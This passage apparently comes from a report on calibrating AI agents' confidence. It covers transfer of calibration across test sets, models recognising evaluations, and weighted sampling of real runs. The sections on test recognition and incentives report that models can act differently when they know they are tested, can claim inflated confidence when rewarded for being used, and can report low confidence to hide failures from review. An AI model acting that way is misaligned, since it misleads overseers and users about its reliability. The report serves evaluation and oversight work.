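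Real customers may also disagree with the automatic check about what counts as success. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent that predicted the check perfectly would therefore give the company almost no information about whether its customers thought the task was done. Customers aren't always right either, because they may not notice a wrong database entry or know the store's policy. The company has to decide which kind of success the confidence figure should refer to before it can measure calibration.

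### Evidence from moving between test sets

No published study seems to have compared an agent's calibration in a simulator with its calibration on similar live work. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both report an "expected calibration error" that measures the gap between success rates with simulated and real customers. Neither group asked the agent for its confidence.

The nearest evidence comes from moving a correction between test sets. These are further results from Zhang and colleagues' transfers, for the version of their calibrator with fewer features:

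| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted there | AUROC | AUROC if fitted there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |

Moving from short factual questions to graduate-level science tripled ECE but lowered AUROC by much less. In the earlier transfer from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking also worsened less than the probabilities did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the good transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA to the short answers both sets require, but similar success rates on the two sets could explain it just as well.

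Calibration training also transfers unevenly. *CALIBER* reports that a model trained on mathematics became better calibrated on two other question sets, but its confidence still deviated from its accuracy there. Hathidara repeated his training in TextWorld after ALFWorld, which tests whether the method works in both games but not whether an agent trained in one stays calibrated in the other. All of these comparisons are between tests, where someone has written the task and checked that it has an answer, so the difference between tests and real use may well be larger.

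### Agents that recognize a test

A simulation could also mislead if an agent recognizes that it is being tested and reports its confidence differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work in which frontier models, when asked, did much better than chance at telling records of tests from records of real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real users' prompts using only the model's internal activity, although the two kinds of prompt came from different sources and probably differed in style.

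Models can behave differently when they notice they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and the bias fell sharply in almost all the models. But according to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the effects on safety-related behavior vary in size and direction between models, and one study of open-weight reasoning models found small effects at most.

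These studies measured behavior other than reported confidence, and no published study seems to have tested whether recognizing a test changes the probability of success that an agent reports. An agent might report lower probabilities because it expects someone to check them. It might instead report the same probabilities and work harder, which would also change its calibration. An evaluator could easily test for these effects by adding the extra sentence from *Value Leakage* to half the runs on the same tasks and comparing mean confidence, success rate and AUROC between the halves.

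Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during simulations and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates in the two settings, except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of their colleagues' real work with a coding agent, to separate signs of testing in the task from those in the environment. Realistic files may not help if nobody would yet give the task to an agent.

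The evidence that incentives distort confidence is more direct. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told the model its true chance of success each time, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks where it had to estimate its own accuracy. This is another reason to distrust a simulated result, separate from whether the agent recognizes a test. An agent may be less well calibrated in a product that rewards it for being used than in a simulator that doesn't.

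### Checking real runs

Before launch, a company can have people complete a small set of the simulated tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. The set can include easy and hard tasks from each area of the company's work. After launch, the company needs outcomes from real runs, and how it chooses those runs strongly affects the results.

Measuring calibration only on the runs that people already review takes the least extra work, but it can miss overconfidence in the other runs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests. It gives 800 of them a 90% chance of success and completes them alone, and it gives the other 200 a 30% chance and escalates them to reviewers. The reviewers find that the agent's work was right in 60 of the 200, or 30%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But only 560 of the other 800 succeeded, or 70%, so the agent was 20 points overconfident on the requests that nobody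 checked.

To find them, the company has to label a random sample that includes runs the agent completed alone. It might check 80 of the 800, of which we would expect about 56 to be successes. It can't simply pool these with the 200 escalated runs, because that would give a success rate of 116 in 280, or 41%. Each of the 80 stands for ten runs, so it should count ten times:

(60 + 10 × 56) / (200 + 10 × 80) = 62%.

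The same weights apply to the mean confidence, the Brier score and the other measures. In general, each run's weight is 1 divided by its chance of being selected.

When a human takes over an escalated run halfway, the company can't see whether the agent would have succeeded on its own. To find out, it can let the agent finish some of these runs in a copy of the environment, or have the reviewer judge a finished patch before repairing it. If the company records outcomes only for the tasks the agent did alone, it never learns whether the agent was right to doubt the others. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit this by reporting low confidence on a task it expects to fail, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail.

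A modest sample is often enough for a base-rate correction. If 25 of 100 randomly chosen runs succeed, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 17% to 33%. The corrected value for the 60% in the earlier example is then between 27% and 48%, and the task should go to a reviewer at any value in that range.

A random sample of runs can easily miss rare, costly failures. If one run in 1,000 deletes a customer's records, a random sample of 300 runs will include no deletions about 74% of the time. Even if the company finds none in 300 runs, it can't rule out a rate of 1%, which at $100,000 per deletion would cost $1,000 per run on average. The company can sample high-stakes runs more heavily and reweight the results to correct for this. It can also stage such cases in simulation, but these are the cases an agent is most likely to recognize as tests.

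The company should repeat the measurements whenever it changes the model, because a correction fitted to one model can make another's calibration worse. Smaller updates may do less damage. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separate confidence estimator kept working across several training stages of a model, but became less consistent on versions whose training had changed how they reasoned.

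If AUROC has not dropped much but the probabilities no longer match success rates, the company can fit a new Platt curve to the weighted sample. If AUROC has fallen close to 0.5, the company should decide what to escalate by the type of task and the cost of failure until it has a better confidence signal.
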